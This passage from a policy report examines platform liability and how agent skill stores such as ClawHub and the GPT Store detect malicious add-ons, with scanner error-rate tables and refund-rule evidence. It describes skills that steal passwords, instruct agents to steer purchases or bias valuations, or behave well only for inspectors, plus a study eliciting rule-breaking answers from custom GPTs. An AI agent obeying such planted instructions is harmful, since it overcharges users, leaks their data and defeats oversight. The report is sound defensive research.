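In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, many of them in both. It tested them with AI-generated pictures of women. An analytics firm estimated that the apps had been downloaded 705 million times in total and had brought in $117 million in revenue. Apple removed 28 of the apps after hearing about the findings, and Google suspended several.

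The download figure overstates the harm because many of these apps also do ordinary things such as swapping faces or making short videos, which is probably part of why they passed review. A reviewer who uploads a picture of a dog sees a harmless image editor. The problem appears only when someone uploads a picture of a colleague and asks for something harmful. The warranty skill is hard to judge before listing for the same reason.

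Money is a weaker explanation here than it is for scam ads. At a 30% commission, the two stores together would have earned about $35 million from these apps over several years, which is trivial for companies of their size. More likely, neither had a strong enough reason to keep checking the apps after approving them. The apps' users are content and don't complain, and the woman in a photograph may never learn which app made the picture, or that it exists.

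### Finding agents that steer purchases or collect data

Complaints, payments and identifiable sellers all helped with detection in these cases, but agents often provide fewer of them:

| Problem | Does the victim notice? | Is there a payment to trace? | Can the platform tell who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam ad | Usually, after losing money | Yes, but often outside the platform | Only if it verifies advertisers |
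| Toy with toxic chemicals | Rarely | Yes | Usually, if it checks sellers |
| App that undresses people | Often not | Sometimes, through the store | Yes, if the developer's details are real |
| Skill that steers purchases | Rarely | Yes, but it looks normal | Only if the store verifies authors |
| Skill that collects data | Almost never | No | Only if the store verifies authors |

Suppose a shopping skill always sends the agent to a shop that pays the skill's author a commission. A vacuum cleaner costs £139 there and £125 elsewhere. The buyer gets a working vacuum cleaner within their £150 limit and doesn't know they overpaid by £14, so a skill store that relies on complaints will be slow to discover the problem.

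Mystery shopping would work much better. A tester could give the agent 100 shopping tasks for which the best offer is known. If the agent picks the same shop 90 times, although that shop has the best offer in only 20, something is probably wrong. A single purchase wouldn't show this, because the agent might have had a good reason for its choice, such as faster delivery. The test accounts should look like those of ordinary customers, as they did in France. Otherwise, a skill designed to cheat could behave well only for inspectors.

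A fine gives a platform little reason to look for violations if it earns more from them than it would pay. If an assistant provider takes £2 of the commission on each of a million steered purchases, a £1 million fine still leaves it £1 million ahead. Fining each violation, as Taiwan does, can work even if regulators miss most of them. If a platform earned $1,000 from each scam ad, a $180,000 fine per ad would cancel the profit even if regulators caught only one ad in 180.

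Data collection is harder to detect because the user may not notice any loss. A skill that reads someone's email to find receipts could also copy the whole address book. Stores might ask authors to declare what they collect, but self-declaration has a poor record. In 2023 Mozilla compared the privacy labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' own privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Google objected that a company's privacy policy often covers more than one product. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the labels were accurate.

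A store could plant a made-up contact in a test email account and install one skill at a time. If a message later arrives at the contact's address, the skill has probably leaked it. This would catch a skill author who uses stolen data carelessly but not one who stores it for later, so the store would also need to restrict which parts of the mailbox the skill can read.

Verifying authors would make bans last longer, but Taiwan's experience suggests that some bad authors would move to stores that don't verify them. The open skill format makes moving easy. Stores could share their lists of banned authors, but a shared list would stop few banned authors from joining a store that lets people sign up under any name.

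## Does supervision improve when the intermediary must pay?

Supervision usually improves when an intermediary must pay for harm it can detect and stop, though some of the harm then moves to where the payment rule doesn't apply. The best recent evidence comes from British banks, which have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer scams since October 2024. Anti-money-laundering law is a cautionary example because it penalises banks heavily for missing a criminal but hardly at all for turning away an honest customer.

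### Bank-transfer scams in the UK

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money from their own account, perhaps by posing as a builder or a bank. Many large banks refunded some of these losses under a voluntary code that began in 2019. The code's members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned.

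Refunds are now compulsory for scams that use Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money then covers half, so a firm that opens an account for a fraudster shares the loss even when the victim banks elsewhere. The cap is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. It can also refuse customers who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to crypto exchanges or ordinary disputes with sellers.

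In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying claims, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics counts nearly all confirmed APP scams, including many that the rule excludes, so its figure is lower, at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently.

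The effect on fraud is harder to establish. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But the trade body UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Seers. The figures conflict mostly because Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim paid, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closed the claim, which may be a year or more later for a fake investment. UK Finance (2026) objects that counting by payment date misses recent scams that victims haven't yet noticed. This objection is fair, so the 21% is a reasonable estimate for scams that victims notice quickly, but a poor guide to investment and romance scams.

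The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud, which had the most to lose, cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut them by 23% at most. Some of this may be chance, since a firm that had an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway. But firms also told the evaluators that the new liability had prompted or sped up their controls. The PSR had been publishing comparisons of the largest banks' fraud records since October 2023, and Frontier Economics found little sign that publication alone changed what banks did.

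The rule is easier to defend as protection for victims than as a saving for society. Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Annual losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, also rose by £39 million, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, and slow scams fell as much as quick ones, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better because fraud would otherwise have kept growing, which is plausible, but nobody can observe how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

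Critics also feared that guaranteed refunds would make people careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, but they said this exception was hard to use, so the low figure is weak evidence that people remained careful. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so it is unlikely to have made most people take more risks.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the effect on legitimate payments. Firms gave the evaluators no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were harmless. Frontier Economics quotes one firm that had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". A payment provider reported that its purchase completion rate fell by about ten percentage points after one firm made customers use a card reader when they first paid a shop by bank transfer. The number of Faster Payments still grew by 12% in the rule's first year,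 so customers evidently didn't abandon the system. But the cost estimates leave out the harm from delayed wages and wrongly frozen accounts. A regulator that copied the rule for agents should collect those numbers from the start.

### Card payments

Cash machines provided an early test of who should pay. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, while British banks could often insist that their systems didn't make mistakes. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, because staff who could dismiss complaints became careless. Other differences between the two countries could have mattered, but the explanation is convincing.

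In a card chargeback, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which returns the money and can recover it from the merchant through the merchant's bank. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the merchant bears the loss in most online sales unless it wins the dispute or has used an authentication method that makes the issuing bank responsible for fraud. Chargeflow sells dispute software to merchants, so it has a reason to emphasise their risks.

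Card networks can also use liability to spread a safeguard. From October 2015, they made American shops pay for counterfeit-card fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the shop couldn't read the chip. Visa reported that by March 2019 this kind of fraud had fallen by 87% at the shops that had upgraded. Criminals shifted towards online purchases, where chips don't help, much as British scammers seem to have shifted towards international transfers.

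Chargebacks can also cause over-removal. Visa's monitoring programme can penalise merchants that have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, if these exceed 1.5% of their online sales. In a hypothetical example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of a shop's ordinary orders and 6% of those placed by agents. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the overall rate is 1.68%. Because a shop in that position can't fix faulty agents, it might block all agents, including careful ones.

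### Amazon and other people's products

American courts disagree about whether Amazon must pay when a product from an independent seller injures someone. Angela Bolger suffered severe burns when a replacement laptop battery exploded. The seller, a Hong Kong company, never answered her lawsuit, but Amazon had stored the battery, charged her for it and shipped it. A California appeals court ruled in 2020 that Amazon could be strictly liable, partly because it could pressure sellers to make safer products and might be the only company an injured buyer could reach.

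The Texas Supreme Court decided the opposite in 2021, in a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and shipped that product too, but the court held that it wasn't a seller under Texas law because it had never owned the remote. This reasoning makes the buyer's protection depend on who owns the product under Amazon's agreement with its supplier, which gives platforms a reason to avoid taking ownership.

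The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission used a different law. In July 2024 it found that Amazon was legally a distributor of more than 400,000 items that it had stored and shipped for other sellers, including carbon monoxide detectors that didn't sound an alarm. In January 2025 the commission ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds. Amazon sued to overturn the order that March.

Amazon changed its policy after the early rulings. From September 2021 it offered to pay valid injury and property claims of up to $1,000 itself, and it told larger sellers to carry liability insurance. These steps help victims, but there is no good before-and-after measurement of whether liability made the products safer. In the Swedish test of toys and electronics, shops that chose their own stock did much better than marketplaces, which is consistent with the theory but does not prove it.

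### Anti-money-laundering duties

Banks must check who their customers are, monitor their transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. A bank can be fined heavily for missing money laundering but usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer, and in many countries it isn't allowed to tell the customer about the report.

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how larger fines can make this system less informative. A bank that fears fines reports more transactions, including ones it thinks are probably innocent, and investigators then struggle to find the reports that matter. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. This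 is consistent with a lot of defensive reporting, though the other 96% may still have been useful, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank.

Closing an account can be even safer for the bank than reporting it. Suppose a small money-transfer firm brings a bank £500 a year in profit, and proper monitoring costs £3,000. The bank will close the account even if it believes the firm is honest, and it will do the same to every similar firm. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer businesses that it would stop serving them. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. It had to go to court to keep its account temporarily.

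The Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the US border with Mexico and estimated that 80% had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. This is strong evidence that banks close accounts for this reason. Some of the customers who lost accounts were presumably criminals, but the survey can't show how many, so it is weak evidence of how often banks are wrong.

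These penalties don't reliably prevent under-enforcement either. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years, according to the US Justice Department. Rare, huge fines can frighten careful banks into excluding honest customers, while careless banks assume they won't be caught. Under a refund rule, banks pay smaller amounts more regularly, which makes the expense harder to ignore and lets them plan for it.

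### Who pays for an agent's mistake in late 2026?

Payment companies have mostly settled what happens when a criminal takes over an agent's payment credentials, but not when the agent itself makes a mistake. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* explains that the issuing bank generally carries the fraud risk if the agent has authenticated properly. It finds no clear answer on who is liable when a buyer's agent chooses the wrong item or exceeds its authority. This gap already matters because agents were making live purchases from participating European merchants by July, according to Visa (2026).

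Visa's October 2026 rules require an agent to buy only within criteria the cardholder has set. But they also make the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Visa can expel a provider that breaks the rules, but expulsion doesn't refund anyone. The rules contain no separate procedure for agent disputes, so Chargeflow expects the ordinary procedures to apply. It is unclear how much weight a bank would give the responsibility clause.

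American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error, if the agent sends the company the customer's authenticated instructions. In its April announcement, American Express said this protection would come "in the future", subject to terms, but didn't specify whether it or the merchant would absorb the loss.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November for some US subscribers. Users approve the merchant, items and amount with a biometric check before each purchase, which should prevent most accidental overspending. Under the Wallet's terms, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's general terms also make users responsible for their agents' actions and payments (*OpenAI Service Terms*) and cap the company's liability at $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater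 (*Limitation of Liability*). Consumer law in some countries may override such terms.

The law is no clearer. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a US bank transfer counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. Credit-card buyers have more room to dispute charges for goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. In the UK, payment firms generally bear the losses from unauthorised transactions, but Pinsent Masons says it is unclear what "unauthorised" means once a user has given an agent a monthly budget. The Treasury asked in July whether the rules on consent and liability should change, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services*.

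British credit-card users may also lose protection under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card lender jointly liable with the seller for many purchases between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? warns that a bank might refuse a claim because a third-party shopping agent stood between the buyer and the seller.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let users choose whether to confirm every agent purchase, only those that meet set limits, or none. It doesn't allocate chargeback losses.

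### A £300 vacuum cleaner

Suppose the woman from the earlier example again sets a limit of £150, and this time her agent pays £300 for a vacuum cleaner. It had read in a skill that expensive models last longer. The British scam refund wouldn't help her, because she paid a real shop by card and received a real vacuum cleaner.

To compare the possible rules, assume that one purchase in 1,000 goes over the limit and that each such mistake costs £150. The average loss is then 15p per purchase. The prevention costs below are also invented:

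| Who pays? | How could they prevent it? | Cost per purchase | Overspending prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Check and approve every basket | 10p of her time | Nearly all |
| Deployer (the assistant provider) | Compare the total with the limit before paying | 0.1p | Nearly all |
| Platform (the agent store) | Test the skill with many different budgets | 2p | One third |

If the user pays for losses, it is worth checking every basket, because 10p of effort avoids a 15p loss. But then the agent saves her much less time. If she doesn't check, she bears the loss, while the provider, which could have prevented it with a hundredth of the effort, risks only its reputation. Visa's responsibility clause and OpenAI's terms put her in roughly this position.

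If the deployer must pay for overspending, it will spend 0.1p on a check that saves it almost 15p, and nobody has to tell it how to run the check. The case is less clear if the user said only "nothing too expensive", but the deployer could ask her for a spending limit before shopping. If she typed £500 by mistake, she should bear the loss. The deployer should also be able to ask for the vacuum cleaner back, because otherwise some users would welcome overspending.

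If the store must pay for overspending, it will test the shopping skill, since spending 2p on testing avoids 5p of losses. It would still owe another 10p for mistakes it can't prevent, because it never sees the shopper's spending limit. A store that earns 1p per purchase would therefore do better to delist every shopping skill. It makes more sense to charge the store only when it kept listing a skill after learning that the skill caused overspending.

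The woman shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. The provider could refund her within days and then recover a share from the store or the skill's author, as British banks do with each other. An equal split would be simple but unfair to a store that had no warning. Dividing the refund by fault leads to disputes, and even with a fixed 50:50 split, some British firms have had to assign staff to recover the other half.

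Her bank might be able to prevent the purchase just as easily if it received the limit along with the payment request. Visa's *Security and Trust* says its network already checks agent purchases against users' limits in real time. The chip-card approach would fit well here, and the company that received the limit but failed to apply it would bear the loss. This would also help people who run an agent at home and have no assistant provider to claim against. The shop is the worst candidate to bear the loss because it saw only a valid order for £300, yet it often pays under ordinary chargeback rules.

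### Which losses suit compulsory refunds?

Compulsory refunds suit losses that have a clear monetary value, leave a record and could have been cheaply prevented by whoever must pay the refund. Spending over a stated limit qualifies, as do duplicate orders and purchases made after the user has told the agent to stop. The record needs to include the user's instructions as well as the receipt. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) recommends keeping the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs. Because the provider holds this record, a provider that can't produce it should lose the dispute. Applying Britain's £100 deduction to agents would be a mistake because it would wipe out small claims, such as the £39 overspend in the earlier example.

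Refunds from the provider work less well when a purchase is merely disappointing. If the agent followed its instructions but bought an ugly vacuum cleaner, the shop's return policy is a better remedy. Making the provider pay would push it towards asking for approval before every purchase.

Rules that make the intermediary pay also fail when the victim doesn't notice the loss. A buyer whose agent was steered into paying £14 too much won't file a claim, so a regulator or the platform has to find the pattern and order refunds for everyone affected. A leaked address book has no obvious price, and its victims include people who never used the agent.

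Liability is least suitable for harms where an agent helps its user hurt someone else, for example by sending threats or laundering money. The user won't complain, the damage may far exceed what the provider earns, and the provider often can't tell guilty customers from innocent ones without an expensive investigation. Unlimited liability for these harms would give agent providers the same reason to drop whole groups of customers that banks have had.

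## How well do agent stores police themselves now?

Agent stores usually remove malicious add-ons once researchers report them, but are much worse at finding them on their own. Their automated scanners miss some malicious skills and flag a far larger number of harmless ones. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT Store and ClawHub, the skill store for the open-source agent OpenClaw.

### Custom GPTs that break OpenAI's rules

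OpenAI reviews each custom GPT with automated and human checks before it appears in the GPT Store. Its rules ban GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship and forbid using the platform for academic cheating or for compromising other people's privacy.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well the review works. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework" and found 782 testable GPTs, which they grouped as romantic, cybersecurity or academic. For each GPT, the AI model GPT-4o used the title and description to write five direct requests for answers that would break the relevant rule. For example, a cybersecurity GPT might be asked how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of OpenAI's rule. A GPT failed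 if even one of its five answers broke the rule.

Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The automated judge seems reliable enough for this purpose, since it agreed with a human reviewer on 39 of 40 answers.

The 58.7% failure rate applies to GPTs the researchers picked because they were likely to break the rules, not to the whole store. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, identified only 2,051 violators among 755,297 custom GPTs, or 0.3%, though it presumably missed many. The 98.0% is still embarrassing, since anyone can search the store for "girlfriend". Rodriguez and colleagues collected their sample in under 25 minutes and tested all of it for about $10, so expense can't explain why OpenAI hadn't done the same.

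Most of the violations came from the underlying model. The researchers sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4 and got usable results for 688 of the GPTs. Of these, 382 had failed, and GPT-4 failed on the same requests in 348 cases (91%). One popular GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. Delisting it would achieve little, because ordinary ChatGPT would write the essay too. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to change its own model, which makes it an awkward supervisor.

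The romantic GPTs are a clearer failure of the store. OpenAI's rule bans GPTs *dedicated* to romance, so ordinary ChatGPT doesn't break it by going along with a romantic prompt once. Some creators had deliberately written romantic personas, and some had linked to outside services that offered similar chatbots. OpenAI could have removed these GPTs from the store without changing the model.

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI thanked them and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, which they considered unworkable for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. OpenAI has replaced the models in this study several times since, so current failure rates could be very different. But whatever model it runs, a store that can't accept several hundred well-documented reports at once will be slow to act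 on them.

### ClawHub's first wave of malicious skills

ClawHub's problem is more dangerous because OpenClaw usually runs on a person's own computer, where an installed skill can often use whatever files and accounts the agent can. The store also grew fast after OpenClaw went viral in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills in March and 65,175 in June. Of the June skills, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so ClawHub can't expect users to do much of the checking.

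By early February, attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills that looked like useful tools but stole passwords and other private data. Koi, which sells security products, found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it audited and later raised its count to 824 as the store grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues). Snyk, which also sells security products, confirmed far fewer, 76 among 3,984, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). Eight of those 76 were still available when the paper was published. Snyk hadn't had time to check everything its scanner flagged, so 76 is not a full count.

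ClawHub responded by sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines and uses an AI model to describe what the skill's code does. OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would approve skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily, and authors could email to contest a wrong result. OpenClaw acknowledged in the announcement that scanning was "not a silver bullet". ClawHub has since added its own AI review and scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent.

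The new checks helped, but some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five on ClawHub between February and May, including a supposed financial adviser that recommended products through links that paid its author. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a search of about 150,000 skills from seven stores. A new detector flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of those, 262 were in three stores that already advertised security checks, including ClawHub, and none of the 262 had been disclosed before.

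Other stores don't scan at all. SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, had no scanner, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

### Scanners that rarely agree

Scanners often disagree about the same skill. Xiong and Zhang compared three sets of results that ClawHub publishes. One came from a language model that reads the skill, one from static analysis, which searches the text and code for known patterns, and one from VirusTotal. All three gave a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. They therefore disagreed on 23,702 skills, or 38% of those compared.

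To find out which scanner was right, two people examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They drew the skills from a pool of 276 whose exact files they could match to an archive. They judged that 69 deserved a flag. The table gives the results, weighted to represent all 276 skills. Sensitivity is the share of skills deserving a flag that the scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Share of its flags that were right | False positive rate |
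|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 18.72% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 4.62% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 15.46% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. A missed flag isn't necessarily missed malware, because the reviewers flagged any definite concern that a person ought to check, including risks to privacy or money. The pool is also tiny and provides little information about skills added after March. Still, the results show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is fine.

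Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, found even less agreement. They compared results from VirusTotal, static analysis and NVIDIA's SkillSpector for 67,453 skills on ClawHub at the end of May. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, while all three flagged 0.69%. For 81.9% of the flagged skills, only one scanner raised a flag.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware in the files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent risky powers, which a harmless skill can also need. One skill that copies meeting notes to a user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score, although ClawHub's overall verdict was clean. A skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it accepted commands through channels it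 hadn't properly disclosed.

Simple voting rules don't work well with scanners like these. A store that deleted every skill with at least one flag would lose more than half its catalogue. If it acted only when all three scanners agreed, it would miss at least 192 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final review judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. That review combines the scanners' results with other information, such as who published the skill, but a language model makes the decision, so its verdicts don't reliably show which skills are malicious. It also rated 37.8% of all skills suspicious, and people will soon learn to ignore a warning that appears so often.

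There is good evidence that many flags are false alarms. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that the share of skills failing a store's scanner in March ranged from 3.8% for one scanner on the store Skills.sh to 41.9% for ClawHub's own. For 2,887 flagged cases, they then used a language model to compare the skill with the software project it came from. A skill that reads login keys, for example, is less alarming if it belongs to a well-documented project for managing servers. After this comparison, only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

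The 0.52% is probably too low, because a criminal can also write a respectable-looking project, and the model read only part of each one. The check also left out ClawHub, whose skills have no linked project to compare them with. But two researchers independently reviewed 18 of the flagged projects and thought all of them were benign. Checking a skill this way cost about one cent.

### Error rates of six detectors

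Yang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of detectors so far, running six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some of the skills came from real stores, and some had been written as tests by other researchers. Several detectors rely on a separate AI model, so the table shows each of those with the model that gave it the best overall score.

| Detector | Stores that use it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
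|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | None (community tool) | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skillscan-security | None (community tool) | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| ClawHub's rule-based engine | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |

Cisco's skill-scanner had the best overall score of the detectors that stores have adopted, but the free community tool skill-vetter scored higher. ClawHub's own engine wrongly flagged none of 591 harmless skills, but it caught hardly any harmful ones. Using it alongside other scanners is reasonable, since a store could block whatever it flags with little risk to honest authors. Still, the result is statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.5%, and at that upper limit about 500 skills would be wrongly flagged in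 a store of 100,000.

The most common cause of false alarms was access to passwords, keys or local settings, which many legitimate skills need. A detector blocked one skill that makes phone calls for the user because it sent its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in.

Detectors that use a language model often detected malicious behaviour but rated it too minor to block. AI-Infra-Guard flagged a financial skill that told the agent to bias its company valuations, but classified this as a compliance issue and not a security threat. Skill-vetter classified instructions to favour one vendor as a quality problem. A detector built to find malware may therefore pass a shopping skill that steers every purchase to a shop that pays the skill's author.

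Detectors can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times on one set of real skills, using the same model each time. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on about 64.3% of them and skill-scanner on about 16.3%. Verdicts changed much less often on most other sets, but an author whose skill fails one day and passes the next still has good reason to doubt that the store is applying a rule.

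### Why most flags are false

In the earlier scanner example, about five out of six flags were wrong because only 1% of the skills were harmful. Malicious skills in real stores seem to be even rarer.

The usual estimate of how rare malicious skills are comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 98,380 skills from two stores, SkillsMP and skills.rest, in January 2026. Pattern matching and an AI model flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and 762 did something worrying. Two researchers then reviewed those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the skills collected.

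At that rate, a store with 100,000 skills has about 160 malicious ones and 99,840 harmless ones. A detector with skill-vetter's error rates would catch about 149 of the malicious skills, but it would also flag 6.3% of the harmless ones, or about 6,290. Only about 2% of its roughly 6,440 flags would be right. A detector with skill-scanner's error rates would catch three more malicious skills but flag about 11,480 more harmless ones, and fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

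Liu and colleagues describe the 157 as a lower bound, because skills that matched no suspicious pattern were never tested, and a skill that misbehaves only in unusual conditions could have passed the test. When Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills, they confirmed only 95 as malicious. They considered 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear. The stores had removed all 157, so if Yang and colleagues are right, some of those removals were unnecessary. A single publisher had made 85 of the 157, so the count could change a lot if one publisher starts or stops.

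The next table applies skill-vetter's error rates to a store of 100,000 skills under different assumptions about how many are malicious.

| Basis for the assumption | Malicious skills | Caught | Harmless skills flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 95 that Yang and colleagues confirmed | 97 | 90 | 6,294 | 1.4% |
| The 157 from Liu and colleagues | 160 | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
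| The 400 in about 150,000 from *MalSkills* | 267 | 248 | 6,283 | 3.8% |
| Koi's February audit of ClawHub | 11,936 | 11,100 | 5,548 | 67% |

The first three rows lead to the same conclusion, so the dispute over the 157 hardly matters here. The last row, for the February attack, is very different. The same detector would have been correct about two-thirds of the time, so it would have been sensible to block everything it flagged until someone could check. A store could reasonably be stricter during an attack than afterwards.

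A store can't assume that a published error rate will hold for its own catalogue. Yang and colleagues tried skill-vetter on test skills that they hadn't used before. With the same AI model, it missed about 71% of the malicious skills, up from 7.0% in the main comparison, though it flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. A store would have to check a random sample of its own skills to find out its error rate.

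A flag that is right 2% of the time can still be useful. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 6,440 flagged skills would take about 1,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. A large company could easily pay for that, but a volunteer project might not be able to. Deleting them all unread would make sense only if a malicious skill did more than about 42 times as much harm as a useful skill does good. That could well be true of a skill that empties bank accounts, but it is unlikely to be true of one that sells unwanted warranties.

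Better detectors would help most by flagging fewer harmless skills. Of the 620 skills the *MalSkills* detector flagged, 400 were malicious. The other 220 were only about 0.15% of the harmless skills. If a detector with that false positive rate caught 149 malicious skills, about half of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the *MalSkills* detector missed, though, and a detector that flags fewer skills may well miss more malicious ones.

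A second check on flagged skills could also remove many false alarms. Comparing all 6,440 flagged skills with their source projects would cost about $65 at the price Holzbauer and colleagues paid, much less than paying someone for a year. A second scanner would help less if it flagged the same legitimate behaviour as the first, such as logging in to a service.

### What can a store learn before it lists a skill?

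Before listing a skill, a store can read its instructions and code, check whether the permissions it requests fit its stated purpose, and find out who wrote it. These checks work best on skills that would harm anyone who installed them, such as one that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. It is worth delaying a suspicious listing because the harm happens the first time someone uses the skill.

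Running a skill in an isolated test environment gives better evidence than reading it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, under 4% of the skills that looked suspicious when read turned out to be malicious, compared with 21% of those that also did something worrying when run. Worrying behavior in a test still doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, because many of the other 79% were legitimate tools for tasks like security testing.

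A skill can change after a store has reviewed it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills loaded instructions or code from outside addresses, so whoever controlled the address could alter what the skill did without submitting anything new. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two other stores that linked to abandoned projects, which a stranger could have taken over. ClawHub prevents such takeovers by keeping its own copy of each skill. Other stores could do the same, and all stores could refuse skills that fetch new instructions from elsewhere unless the author gives a good reason.

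The review also can't establish how much damage the skill could do, because this depends on where it runs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that the same skill runs in a confined environment on one of Anthropic's services but can run with all the user's privileges on another. A store could ask skill authors to declare which files and services a skill needs, and the agent could then block everything else, but the current skill format doesn't require agents to enforce such declarations.

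Some skills, such as the warranty skill and those that steer purchases, cause harm that shows up only in use, so the store needs to learn what happened after installation. OpenAI can look at what custom GPTs do on its own servers, but ClawHub usually can't watch an agent on someone's home computer. ClawHub's daily scans only re-examine the skill's files, so they can't detect what the skill made the agent buy.

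If a store relies on watching a skill's behaviour after release, some users will already have been harmed by the time it spots a problem. According to Li and colleagues, one malicious campaign in July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. A store could limit the harm by releasing a new skill to a few hundred users at first and extending access only if nothing suspicious happens.

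Stores could also focus their best reviewers on the skills that people use most. On ClawHub, the most popular 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of all downloads in June, and the top 10% for 47%. Even a small team could carefully review 650 skills by hand. Download counts are easy to inflate, so reviewers would spend some of their time on skills that hardly anyone uses. But reviewing those skills would still make it harder for a malicious one to attract real users through fake popularity.

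## Can a platform see and control what an agent does?

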